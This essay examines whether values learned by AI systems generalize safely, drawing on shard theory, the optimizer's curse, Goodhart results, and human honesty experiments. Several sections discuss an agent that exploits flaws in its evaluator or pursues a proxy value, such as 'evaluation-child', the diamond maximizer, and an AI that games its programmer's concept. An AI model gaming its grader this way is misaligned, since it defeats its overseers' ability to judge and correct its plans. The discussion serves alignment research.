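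Soares thinks AI designers should worry about values that are close to the intended ones but not the same. Humans care about their children, which is close to caring about fitness, but would give up their genes if they could keep the children. An AI might care about something equally close to human welfare and be just as willing to give up the part that matters to us.

Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, the philosopher Will MacAskill accepted that evolution shows that training for something does not automatically produce it in new conditions, but he called evolution a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. A defender of the book replied that he had misdescribed its argument. Another critic asked why the book had not addressed an argument about selective breeding from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano had suggested that if careful and friendly people bred humans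 for friendliness, this would probably keep working until the humans they bred were far more capable than anyone alive today.

Breeding is closer to what a developer does, because breeders can see how each generation behaves and select for the quality they want. Christiano expects even breeding to stop working eventually. It also relies on breeders being able to tell real friendliness from a good imitation, which gets harder as the creatures become cleverer than the breeders.

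## Why learned values might not seek extremes

Premise 2 claims that learned values do not push the people who hold them to extremes. Turner defends it by arguing that the smile-maker is dangerous because it searches for whatever scores highest, and that people don't normally make decisions that way. The difference is similar to the one between someone who imitates friendliness so that others will think well of him and a real friend who wants them to do well.

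### Two schoolchildren

In 2022, Turner and Garrett Baker imagined a boy who keeps getting into trouble at school. His mother wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can change what he cares about in one of two ways. He could become "evaluation-child", who cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans, or "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first both boys study. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother, imagines showing it each plan, and picks the plan with the highest rating. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that keep him near the gym, so he starts spending more time there and less on his work. Much later he discovers that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead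 of the usual eight or nine. His mother succeeded in giving him the motive she wanted him to have, a desire for high ratings.

Value-child gets cleverer too, but he has no reason to look for such plans, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work. Turner later described value-child's first morning, when his friends greet him and start talking about the video game Fortnite. Value-child predicts that he will still be thinking about it in his maths class and will learn less, so he asks one of them about problem 3 of the homework and walks away. He thinks about the class and how to pay attention in it, and never asks which plan he would rate as the most diligent.

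Turner calls evaluation-child a *grader-optimizer*, an agent whose main or only goal is a high rating. Using ratings doesn't by itself make someone a grader-optimizer. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't one, but he would be if his only aim in life were to find the plan he would rate most fun.

The distinction matters because almost any evaluator has flaws that a clever enough agent could exploit. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a similarly intelligent agent. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

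### A taste for candy

Value-child's concern for hard work is probably no more precise than his mother's ratings. Turner argues that it doesn't have to be more precise, because a learned value is a collection of influences on decisions, and a mind does not use it to grade every possible plan.

For example, a woman's love of candy might consist of thousands of small habits. When she sees candy, she reaches for it. When she is hungry and a half-formed plan could lead to candy, she adds getting some to the plan. When she is hungry and hears the word "candy", her mouth waters. She would still love candy if she lost this last habit, or if many of the others grew weaker. Turner also imagines two diamond fanatics, one who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white ones. Even with superhuman intelligence, both would make diamonds, while an AI that only wanted high ratings for its diamond-making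 would not.

A value can fail badly in some situations without ruining the rest of a person's life. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this while elsewhere, he can refuse to go there and try to change.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that the main danger is training an AI to hold a different value, rather than the intended value with pieces missing. While teaching an AI to value diamonds, its trainers might mistakenly reward a plan that produced only pictures of diamonds. Or they might strengthen the thought of pretty, transparent rocks, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah also imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, so he takes harder and harder courses and his grades get worse. Turner and Shah can both be right, since Turner is describing how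 much of a value can be lost without ruining it, and Shah is describing how easily training can produce a different one.

Turner also argues that values do the optimizing and are not what a mind optimizes. In programming, a type error is an attempt to do something to one kind of data that makes sense only for another, such as taking the square root of a name. Turner thinks "maximizing a value" is a type error. To maximize something, one needs a function that gives each plan a number:

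*u*: plans → numbers

But a value in Turner's sense is part of a policy, which is a function from mental situations to actions:

*π*: situations → actions

The love of candy influences which actions *π* produces, but it need not rank plans, so there may be no number to maximize. A scientist could measure how strongly the relevant brain cells fire and search for the thought that makes them fire most. But the search would probably find a strange input that happens to activate those cells and might have little to do with getting candy.

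On AXRP, Pope gave a similar example from language models. Researchers trained a small classifier on 200 examples to recognize positive sentiment, and the classifier could then steer a model toward cheerful writing. But searching all possible sentences for the one the classifier rated most positive would probably turn up nonsense. Likewise, people do not want brain surgery that would leave them convinced that everything in the world is going well.

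Turner admits that the point about type errors is somewhat pedantic. When people talk about maximizing their values, they usually mean doing as much as they can for the things they care about, which makes sense. The argument doesn't rule out pursuing candy, or justice, as far as possible.

Byrnes thought the line between values and graders was less sharp than Turner suggested. A grader could consist of a billion patterns with a grade for each, and deleting a few would hardly change its ratings. He also pointed out that an AI's concept of a diamond may differ from its programmer's. If the AI finds a plan that exploits the difference, it has found a clever way to make diamonds by its own standards, but the programmer will feel cheated. This conflict seems to be absent from Turner's description only because the description leaves out the programmer.

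Byrnes thinks people have a kind of grader too, roughly the feeling that a plan is a good idea. It is almost a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do. A hedonist, by contrast, thinks about how to produce the feeling itself. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this, and blamed some of the earlier dispute on unclear writing.

There is still a difference between wanting things in the world and wanting to think well of one's own plans. Most people, most of the time, want things in the world. This protects them from only one kind of extreme, which is deceiving themselves about how good their plans are. An AI that truly valued diamonds and nothing else would have no wish to deceive itself about them, but it might still turn everything within reach into diamond.

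### The optimizer's curse

Even a mind that wants real things will make errors when it judges its plans. The option it scores highest tends to be one it has overestimated, a bias called the *optimizer's curse*. James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the term in 2006, and *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount.

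If the options differ in true worth, searching also does some good. As in regressional Goodhart, a plan's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, its true worth plus an error. Let *V* and *X* be independent standard normal variables, so that on average half of any score is error. If *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, the best-scoring of *n* plans has

expected score = √2 × *m*(*n*)

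expected error = expected true worth = *m*(*n*) / √2

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for up to a hundred million draws:

*m*(*n*) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

| Plans considered | *m*(*n*) | Expected error of the winner | Expected true worth of the winner |
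|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

On these assumptions, a wider search makes people more overconfident but leaves them better off. Someone who considers a million plans overrates the one they choose by 3.4, but it is still much better than the plan they would have chosen from ten. A perfect judge would have found a plan worth 4.87, so the errors lose about 29% of the possible gain, however many plans are considered.

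Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate toward what is typical before comparing it with the others. If a plan scores *U* and the error in that score has a standard deviation of *s*, the best estimate of the plan's true worth is *U* / (1 + *s*²). Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with *s* = 1, while a strange plan scores 6 with *s* = 3. The adjusted scores are 1 and 0.6, so the familiar plan wins. A careful investor does something similar when she distrusts an offer because it looks too good. But she has to know which of her judgements are unreliable, and a wide enough search will tend to find plans where she misjudges how reliable her estimate is.

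### When very large errors are common

These results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extraordinarily rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. They proved that if error and true worth are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold *t* for accepting a plan rises,

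E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*]

In other words, a plan that passes an extremely demanding test is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. They also proved that if the error's tail is light enough and true worth has no upper limit, the accepted plan's expected worth grows without limit.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference by how a plan could get a very high score. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Because more extreme values are so much rarer, a very high score usually comes from a fairly good plan with a fairly large error. If errors are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from one enormous error. A little selection may still help in that case, but stronger selection undoes the gain.

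Suppose *V* is still standard normal, but the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds any *x* ≥ 1 with probability 1/*x*². Among a million plans, the largest overestimate is typically about 850, while the best plan's true value is only about 5. The plan with the highest estimate will therefore almost always be the one with the largest overestimate. Its expected true value is about 0.004, compared with 3.4 when errors are normal.

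It is unclear whether people's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks trained to rate a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They warned that future reward models could differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world. Human misjudgements may well be heavy-tailed too. Most are small, such as expecting a holiday to be slightly better than it is, but occasionally someone puts their life savings into a fraud.

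The assumption that errors are independent of true worth is harder to defend. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that a proxy usually fails in particular circumstances, as when smiles stop indicating happiness once something can manufacture them.

A counterexample from the discussion of this work shows that light tails are not enough without independence. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre plans, which are worth between −1 and 1, and all other plans are scored without error. A plan that scores 10 is then either worth 10 or mediocre with an error of about five standard deviations, and the second kind is vastly more common. An agent that searches hard enough will almost certainly choose a mediocre plan.

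### Avoiding plans that deceive

Turner accepts that nobody can escape the optimizer's curse entirely, but thinks its strength depends on how a mind searches. Someone choosing between three research projects may wrongly reject the second because she was in a bad mood when she thought about it, but that mistake is unlikely to be fatal. Searching through every possible plan would be much more dangerous, because some would be almost perfectly suited to mislead her.

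Turner also claims, more ambitiously, that a mind able to think about its own thinking will avoid plans that would fool its values. Suppose an AI that values diamonds is deciding whether to think about better ways of making them or to simulate hostile superintelligences that would try to manipulate it. It predicts that the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on its methods instead. It does not have to recognize every deceptive plan, as long as it can recognize the kinds of thinking that lead to them.

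One critic argued that an AI that limited its search would lose to a rival that searched for the best of all plans. Turner thought the rival would lose, because it would waste effort seeking out the most deceptive plans and then defending itself against them.

Pope tried a related test on several OpenAI models. He asked each to imagine that it was considering experimental brain surgery on someone and had run a simulation in which the patient was delighted with the result but said he would never have agreed to it beforehand. Two early models recommended operating on the real person, a later one gave an uncertain answer, and GPT-4 said the extreme change in preferences was a reason to worry. This is informal evidence that more capable systems are better at spotting a corrupted judgement, though a system that can spot one may not be motivated to avoid it.

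Even a mind that wants to avoid such errors will make some. A reader called tailcalled imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. Turner agreed this could happen, but pointed out that value-child would be making a mistake he wanted to avoid, whereas evaluation-child looks for his mother's mistakes.

The deception that can happen inside a single mind is harder to explain away. Turner gives the example of someone who wants a golden laptop and dwells on how buying it would stimulate the economy and help people. Her concern for others then also seems to favour the purchase. This is ordinary motivated reasoning, and it resembles what evaluation-child does, because the laptop buyer's desire for luxury leads her to arguments that exploit a weakness in her altruism.

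Shah's main objection applies to any kind of mind. A very useful AI must produce very effective plans, so something must have selected those plans strongly. If the AI compares only two or three plans, they cannot be random ones, so the selection must have happened while it was generating them. If the selection favoured something slightly different from what people want, the plans will be bad for people, whether the AI is tricking an evaluator or pursuing the wrong value.

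The arithmetic of the optimizer's curse partly supports Shah. If a mind considers only five plans, but each is already the best of 200,000 according to the same flawed judgement, the winner is the best of a million and its expected error is the full 3.4. But the habits that bring plans to mind need not rely on that judgement. The baby in shard theory's example learned to reach for juice because reaching got juice into its mouth, and a plan that merely looked good would have brought no reward. Results correct errors this way only in the kinds of situations a learner has already been in, so people lose some of this protection when they gain new powers.

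A defender of Turner's view answered that value-child needs only the right motive, while evaluation-child also needs his mother's ratings to withstand every trick he can think of. Shah replied that both problems arise because it is hard to judge a trained mind's plans accurately, and that a trainer who could do so could make either child safe. In the end, the defender still thought value-child was the more promising design but agreed that this was not obvious. Shah also doubted that reflection makes minds careful enough, because he expects that some people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

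### Breadth and diminishing returns

A mind with only one value may pursue it to the limit without ever being fooled, so Premise 2 also depends on what human values are like. On AXRP, Pope described them as broad, meaning that no simple arrangement of matter, repeated across the universe, would fully satisfy them. People value many different things and care less about each additional copy of any one of them. Pope added that breadth is more than complexity, since many complicated patterns are pointless.

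A simple model shows why diminishing returns matter. Suppose someone divides resources *T* between company, *x*, and music, *y*, and that the worth of the result is *a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*. The best division is

*x* = *aT* / (*a* + *b*) and *y* = *bT* / (*a* + *b*)

Company and music keep the same shares of her spending however rich she becomes. If the worth were *ax* + *by* instead, with no diminishing returns, she would spend everything on company whenever *a* was even slightly larger than *b*.

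This protects only the things she values. If her neighbour's welfare is not in the formula, it gets no share, just as edge instantiation sacrifices whatever a goal leaves out. Diminishing returns also don't make her content with what she has, because the logarithm keeps rising. She would always prefer more, and she might want both a balanced life and all the land in the county.

Diminishing returns prevent extremes only if they apply to every strong value. Suppose they apply to a person's value for music but not for company, so that spending *x* on company and *y* on music is worth *x* + 10 ln *y* to her. Once she has at least 10 units to spend, she does best by spending exactly 10 on music and the rest on company. With 11 units, music gets 91% of her resources, but with 1,000 units it gets 1%. The same values make her seem devoted to music when she is poor and single-minded about company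 when she is rich. People who have only ever had modest resources may not know which of their values would dominate if they had far more.

Human behaviour offers evidence in both directions. Many people *satisfice*, settling for an option that is good enough, but fanatics give up almost everything for one cause. When Filan asked whether shard theory implies broad values, Pope said that the idea came partly from the theory and partly from intuitions about artificial networks. For example, researchers can usually swap neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model with little damage, which suggests to Pope that many partly independent pathways contribute to the output. But those pathways could all serve a single goal, so this is weak evidence that trained minds value many things.

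### Whether competing values settle into one goal

Broad values might not stay broad, because people notice conflicts between their desires and try to resolve them. Filan, who is vegan, told Pope that he turns down meat on principle, not because he dislikes the taste. Pope suggested that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to apply one moral principle to very different cases. Filan wondered whether such influences would eventually turn a collection of shards into something close to an *expected utility maximizer*, an agent that gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

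A familiar argument in decision theory suggests that learned values would seek extremes. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange. After three exchanges she has her original drink and is three pennies poorer. Several theorems show that, given some further assumptions, an agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. A mind that learns not to waste its resources should therefore develop more consistent preferences.

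Pope used to think shards would make every trade that benefited them, along with something like insurance contracts for situations in which they would have little influence. He now thinks this would take far too much computation. Because different shards are active in different situations, a mind would have to predict which situations it will face and work out what each shard favours in all of them. If situations differed in only 50 yes-or-no features, there would be 2⁵⁰ of them, or more than 10¹⁵. Checking a million every second would take about 36 years, and every ten extra features would multiply that time by about a thousand.

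That is a good reason to doubt that any mind will become fully consistent, but an inconsistent mind can still be single-minded. A politician could put ambition first in the few decisions that shape a career and remain muddled about everything else. A faster mind could also resolve more of its internal conflicts.

Pope's better answer is that a consistent goal need not be simple. If someone combined all her values into one utility function, it would be extremely complicated, and it would not amount to maximizing money, because she doesn't want the whole planet turned into money. Someone torn between work and family usually ends up with rules about when each comes first, and seldom gives up either completely. Reflection could make people more consistent in this way without making them extreme. But the example of company and music shows that someone with perfectly consistent values can still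 devote almost everything to one of them once there is enough to divide.

Turner expects the values of a sufficiently intelligent agent to reach an agreement, after which they would no longer mislead one another as in the golden laptop case. One critic complained that shard theorists were neglecting how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had once written about this in some detail, but had burned out before getting past the basics of the theory. So shard theory hasn't worked out how much influence each value would keep. A weak concern for strangers could lose most of its influence in such an agreement, even if nothing had deceived the agent.

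## Whether human restraint comes from values or from weakness

One objection to premise 3, the claim that learned values stay good as their owner gains power, is that people behave well because others can punish them, because they need others' help, and because they lack the means to do worse. This could be true without anyone being secretly cruel, as long as most people would take what they wanted if it were easy and safe.

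### The ring of Gyges

In the second book of *The Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato has a character called Glaucon make the objection. Glaucon, who says he does not believe it himself, describes justice as a bargain. He says the best thing is to wrong others and go unpunished, and the worst is to be wronged and unable to retaliate. Most people are too weak to get the first or avoid the second, so they agree on laws that forbid them to wrong each other. Glaucon adds that a man strong enough to ignore the agreement would be mad to accept it.

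Glaucon then tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon says, both would steal and kill as they pleased, and nobody could tell them apart by what they did.

His brother Adeimantus adds that those who condemn injustice are usually too cowardly, old or weak to commit it. But he thinks upbringing could change this. He says parents praise justice for the reputation it brings, and hardly anyone teaches that injustice is the greatest evil a soul can contain. If people had been taught this from the start, each would have been "his own watchman", and their restraint would not have depended on enforcement.

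The modern version is a reader's reply to Turner and Pope that people get along partly because they have roughly equal power. The reader would not expect decency from a person who had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned that destroying opponents settles any conflict. This prediction differs from Glaucon's because Gyges was a grown man whose neighbours had shaped him before he found the ring, whereas the imagined child would never have had a reason to compromise. The child might therefore behave badly even if most adults would behave well with the ring.

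### Why fear and conscience look alike

Glaucon saw that when people honour a man for seeming just, nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or about the honours. So he imagined a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked, and who suffers for it until he dies.

This is an identification problem. Two causes predict the same observations, so the observations can't show which is at work. Suppose a person could gain *g* by harming someone. Let *q* be the chance that others catch her, *s* what she would then lose, including friends and future help, and *v* what the act would cost her by her own values. If all of these are in the same units, she holds back when

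*v* + *qs* ≥ *g*

If *qs* alone is larger than *g*, she holds back whatever *v* is. Suppose a cashier could steal $100, but doing so would carry a 20% chance of losing a job worth $5,000 to her. Stealing would have an expected loss of $1,000, so her honesty is no evidence of a conscience. If nobody could catch her, her honesty would be evidence that *v* is at least $100, but not that it is anywhere near $1 million.

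The informative cases are therefore those with little or no enforcement, where the explanations make different predictions:

| What holds people back | Nobody can detect the act | The possible gain grows | Others can see the act but not punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Nearly everyone takes all they can | They still take all they can | No change |
| Wish to seem decent | People take as much as they can without arousing suspicion | They take more if it looks innocent | They take less |
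| Conscience | Many take little or nothing | They hold back if the moral cost keeps up with the gain | Little change |

Someone who had merely lacked the means to cheat should behave like the fearful person as soon as an experimenter supplies an opportunity.

### Private dice and coins

In the most common experiment of this kind, people roll a die or flip a coin in private, report the result, and are paid more for higher reports. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but a researcher can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce.

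*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put the results on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the payoff if everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. On a die that pays $1 to $6, that is an average claim of about $4.09. Honest people would average $3.50, and people held back only by fear of punishment would claim $6.

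We can't tell from the average how many people lied. If 23% always claimed the maximum and the rest told the truth, the average would be almost the same. But in nearly every study with six possible outcomes, people reported the second-best one more often than chance would predict. Some of them apparently lied and still passed up the top prize, which makes sense only if they cared how the lie looked to others or to themselves.

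To separate these motives, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn, and the researchers varied the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%. When wins were common, a false claim looked less suspicious, and lying rose by almost 30 percentage points. In another, a computer recorded the true draw. People lied less when they knew this, although the researchers could not link lies to names. Only two of the many explanations the researchers considered fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest.

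Only part of this restraint would therefore weaken in someone who stopped caring what others thought. If people cared only about appearances, they would tend to settle on the same report, and they never did. Byrnes's Approval Reward, the pleasure of imagining approval from someone one admires, makes it somewhat harder to separate restraint that depends on others' opinions from restraint that doesn't, because the imagined audience is present even when a person is alone.

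Honesty in private also varies widely between countries. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, review a study of 2,568 young people, all students, in 23 countries. Each rolled a die twice under a cup and was asked to report the first roll. Reports of one to five earned that many units of money and a six earned nothing, so honest reports would earn 2.5 units on average. National averages ran from 2.96 to 3.96. Because hardly anyone would falsely report a six, multiplying the share of people who reported a six by six gives a rough estimate of the share who were fully honest. This estimate averaged 49% but ranged from 4% to 87% across countries.

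Students claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, which the researchers had measured at least eight years earlier. The average claim in those countries was 3.53, very close to the 3.47 expected if everyone reported the better of their two rolls. In the other countries it was 3.17. Many people seem to allow themselves a lie they can partly justify, and to learn from those around them how big a lie is acceptable. This fits premise 1 but is less encouraging for premise 3, because if institutions help to form a conscience, someone who escapes them for long enough might lose some of it.

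Excuses and accomplices seem to affect honesty within countries too. Shalvi and colleagues report that people lie more when the lie also benefits someone else. About a fifth of 2,716 participants lied as much as they could when two or more people had to lie together. The title of a 2026 study, *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, describes a similar effect.

Findings about what makes people more or less honest need caution. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles and found that 69% were statistically significant. Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, would be significant, and that exact replications of the significant published ones would succeed about 38% of the time. The field has also had retractions and allegations of fabricated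 data. Estimates of how honest people are overall are probably more reliable than findings about any particular influence on honesty, because researchers can publish an average whether it is high or low. Even so, earlier reviewers found signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty and warned that estimates of how dishonest people are might be wrong.

### Lost wallets

People in dice experiments know that researchers are studying them, but *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not know. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, they told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving their name. Each wallet was a transparent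 case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for purchasing power.

Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Fear of punishment does not explain this well, since security cameras, the presence of other people and differences between American states' lost-property laws had little effect. Employees were not keeping the cash either, since the wallets that the team collected still contained more than 98% of it.

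Cohn and colleagues found signs of two other motives. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. And in surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. In the inequality above, *v* rose faster than *g* over this range. If that were true at every scale, no prize would be large enough to corrupt anyone, but Cohn and colleagues showed it only for sums up to $94.

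The results are also evidence against trusting intuition about what others would do, and Glaucon supports his prediction only with intuition. Members of the public guessed that Americans would return 73% of wallets without money, 65% of those with the smaller sum and 55% of those with the larger sum. Leading economists also expected a slight fall for the larger sum.

Replication has been limited. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and got a similar rate of emails, but found that many more employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner. Emails may therefore undercount honesty in some countries. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only this replication and records its outcome as mixed. The rise with larger sums was also observed in people who were less anonymous than Gyges, because the stranger at the counter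 knew where they worked, although cameras did not seem to influence them.

### Sharing with a stranger

In a dictator game, a player receives money and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Abeler and colleagues cite a review in which players gave away an average of 28 cents of each dollar. This seems to be strong evidence that people care about others who cannot reward or punish them.

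But when a researcher hands a player money and invites her to divide it, as in the dictator game, she may conclude that the researcher expects her to give some away. The economist John List tested this in 2007 by changing the options. About 71% of players gave something in the ordinary game. When players could also take a dollar from the other person, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to five dollars, only about 10% did. In 2013 Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer moved the game to bus stops in Las Vegas, where an assistant gave casino chips to someone waiting and mentioned that they could share them with another person nearby. None of the people who were unaware that they were in an experiment shared any chips.

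Dictator games are therefore poor evidence of generosity toward strangers. They also test restraint only indirectly, since keeping a gift harms nobody. The private dice experiments test it more directly, because a person has to do something wrong to gain.

### How small the stakes are

Most of these sums would not change anyone's life. Participants in the 2025 study *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* could earn at most 60 cents from ten die rolls. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, the most anyone could gain by lying was $50. Shalvi and colleagues mention an experiment in which many people refused to tell a single lie for €150. A ruler who could safely steal $1 billion would gain about ten million times as much as an employee who kept the wallet with the most money.

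It is unclear how honesty changes with the size of the reward even within the range researchers have tested, so extending their results to a prize as large as a kingdom would be guesswork. Abeler and colleagues found that larger rewards had almost no effect. An extra dollar moved the average report by −0.005 or +0.003 on their scale, depending on whether they compared different studies or conditions within one study. But Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments and found that dishonesty does depend on the size of the reward.

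Lying in these experiments also does far less harm than tyranny. Misreporting a die roll usually costs a research budget a few dollars. Abeler and colleagues note that people behaved much the same in almost a dozen studies where the money came from another participant, but no one in those studies risked losing a home or a life.

### Rulers with few domestic checks

An experiment cannot ethically give people the chance to kill their opponents with impunity, but some governments have had that chance. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in combat. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

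Rummel drew on published estimates of uneven quality, and his figure of about 62 million for the Soviet Union is far above what most historians accept. The totals are also not adjusted for how many people lived under each kind of government, or for how long. Still, halving the figures for all the undemocratic governments would leave their total about forty times that of the democracies. Learned values did not stop many powerful people from killing on an enormous scale.

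The death toll is a poor guide to how common such rulers are, because Rummel attributed about 151 million of the deaths, or 89%, to just fifteen regimes. Barbara Harff's 2003 study counted cases instead. Of 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was higher under autocracies. Most governments in these crises did not commit mass murder, but this does not show that conscience stopped them, since some may have lacked willing soldiers or feared intervention from abroad.

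Even a perfect count would not reveal how an ordinary person would rule, because rulers are not a random sample. Suppose that one person in twenty would kill to gain or keep power, and that such people are twenty times as likely as others to win it. The odds that a given ruler is one of them are then

(0.05 / 0.95) × 20 ≈ 1.05

so about 51% of rulers would be killers in a population where 95% of people are not. Selection continues after a ruler takes office, since one who refuses to kill rivals may lose power to one who doesn't refuse. Someone who gives up absolute power early also leaves only a short record as an autocrat. And holding power may itself change a person, in which case a ruler's conduct is a poor guide to the values he started with.

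Hereditary monarchs are a useful comparison because they gain power more through birth than ambition. But they could still be punished for how they ruled. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered. Fear might have made some kings merciful, to avoid provoking a revolt, and led others to kill. Much of what rulers do is therefore weak evidence of how people would act with nothing to fear, and power beyond any ruler's would remove a motive for cruelty as well as a motive for restraint.

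One way to avoid the selection problem is to compare the same ruler under different checks. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where he had to work with a parliament, and at the same time the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State. His agents in the Congo forced people to collect rubber and mutilated or killed many who failed to bring enough, while nothing of the kind happened to Belgians. His character was the same in both places, so the difference must come from his situation, though the missing parliament may not be the only cause. His subjects in the Congo were also distant foreigners whom many Europeans regarded as inferior, and he may have felt some concern for Belgians and almost none for the Congolese.

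### How far each explanation survives

Fear of punishment cannot fully explain human restraint. If it did, nearly everyone would claim the highest die roll and keep the wallet with the most money, and most people do neither. Glaucon's claim that no man would keep his hands off what he could safely take is false, at least for small things. The wish to seem decent explains part of this restraint, but people also take less money than they could while still seeming decent.

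A weaker form of the objection remains, which is that many people would act against their conscience for a large enough gain, and enforcement usually keeps such gains out of reach. The stakes in the experiments are too small to test this. The record of rulers supports it for people who win and keep great power, but it could be true of anywhere from a few per cent of other people to nearly all of them.

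This affects the two readings of premise 3 differently. The rulers are strong evidence against the claim that nearly everyone's values would stay good under great power, and the dice and wallet studies are only weak evidence for it. The claim that some people's values would stay good is much harder to refute, because a single secure and decent ruler would support it. That ruler would have to be someone who did not fight for power, did not need to fear losing it, and had much to gain by harming people who could not resist. Few rulers have met even the first two conditions.

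## Whether human values would stay good with unlimited power

Even a secure and decent king would test premise 3 only up to a king's level of power. He would still grow old, depend on others to carry out his orders, and have to accept human nature roughly as he found it. Nobody has ever held power without such limits, so what follows is mostly reasoning about what human values are like and rests on very little observation.

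Unlimited power also brings a new risk, which is that someone might do terrible things while sincerely trying to do good, because she can no longer tell good from bad. This differs from the case of a cashier who starts stealing once nobody can catch her, since the cashier knows that she is stealing.

### Human safety problems

In December 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans. Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they learned from. Attackers can also fool them with *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a photograph of a cat altered so slightly that a person sees no change but an image classifier no longer recognizes the cat. Dai saw no reason to think human values lack similar faults.

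Even an AI that sincerely tried to help could expose these faults. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up and their value judgments became essentially random. It might offer pleasures far more addictive than today's video games and social media. If someone asked it to find what she would like most, it would in effect search for whatever she overrates, another case of the optimizer's curse. It might also produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments.

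Dai's example of an unfamiliar situation is a game on a very powerful computer that accidentally evolves creatures who seem sentient. The player has to decide whether she may switch it off, and whether it makes a difference if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if a second copy with identical creatures is running on the same machine. Leaving the game on is also risky, because if the creatures don't matter, she may be wasting resources that could do a lot of good. Human feelings about killing offer little guidance here because they developed in a world where nobody could restore the dead from a file.

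Other people might also corrupt someone's values on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether the target has started to say and do what they want. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Avoiding all contact with others would keep manipulators away but also stop a person from learning from anyone else.

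One AI researcher objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also served people well in surroundings very unlike those they evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning. Another reader trusted intuition more. If someone's grand theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that killing is wrong may be all that stops them. Gut feelings are a good safeguard there because mass murder is a familiar evil, but they are much less useful to the player with the computer game.

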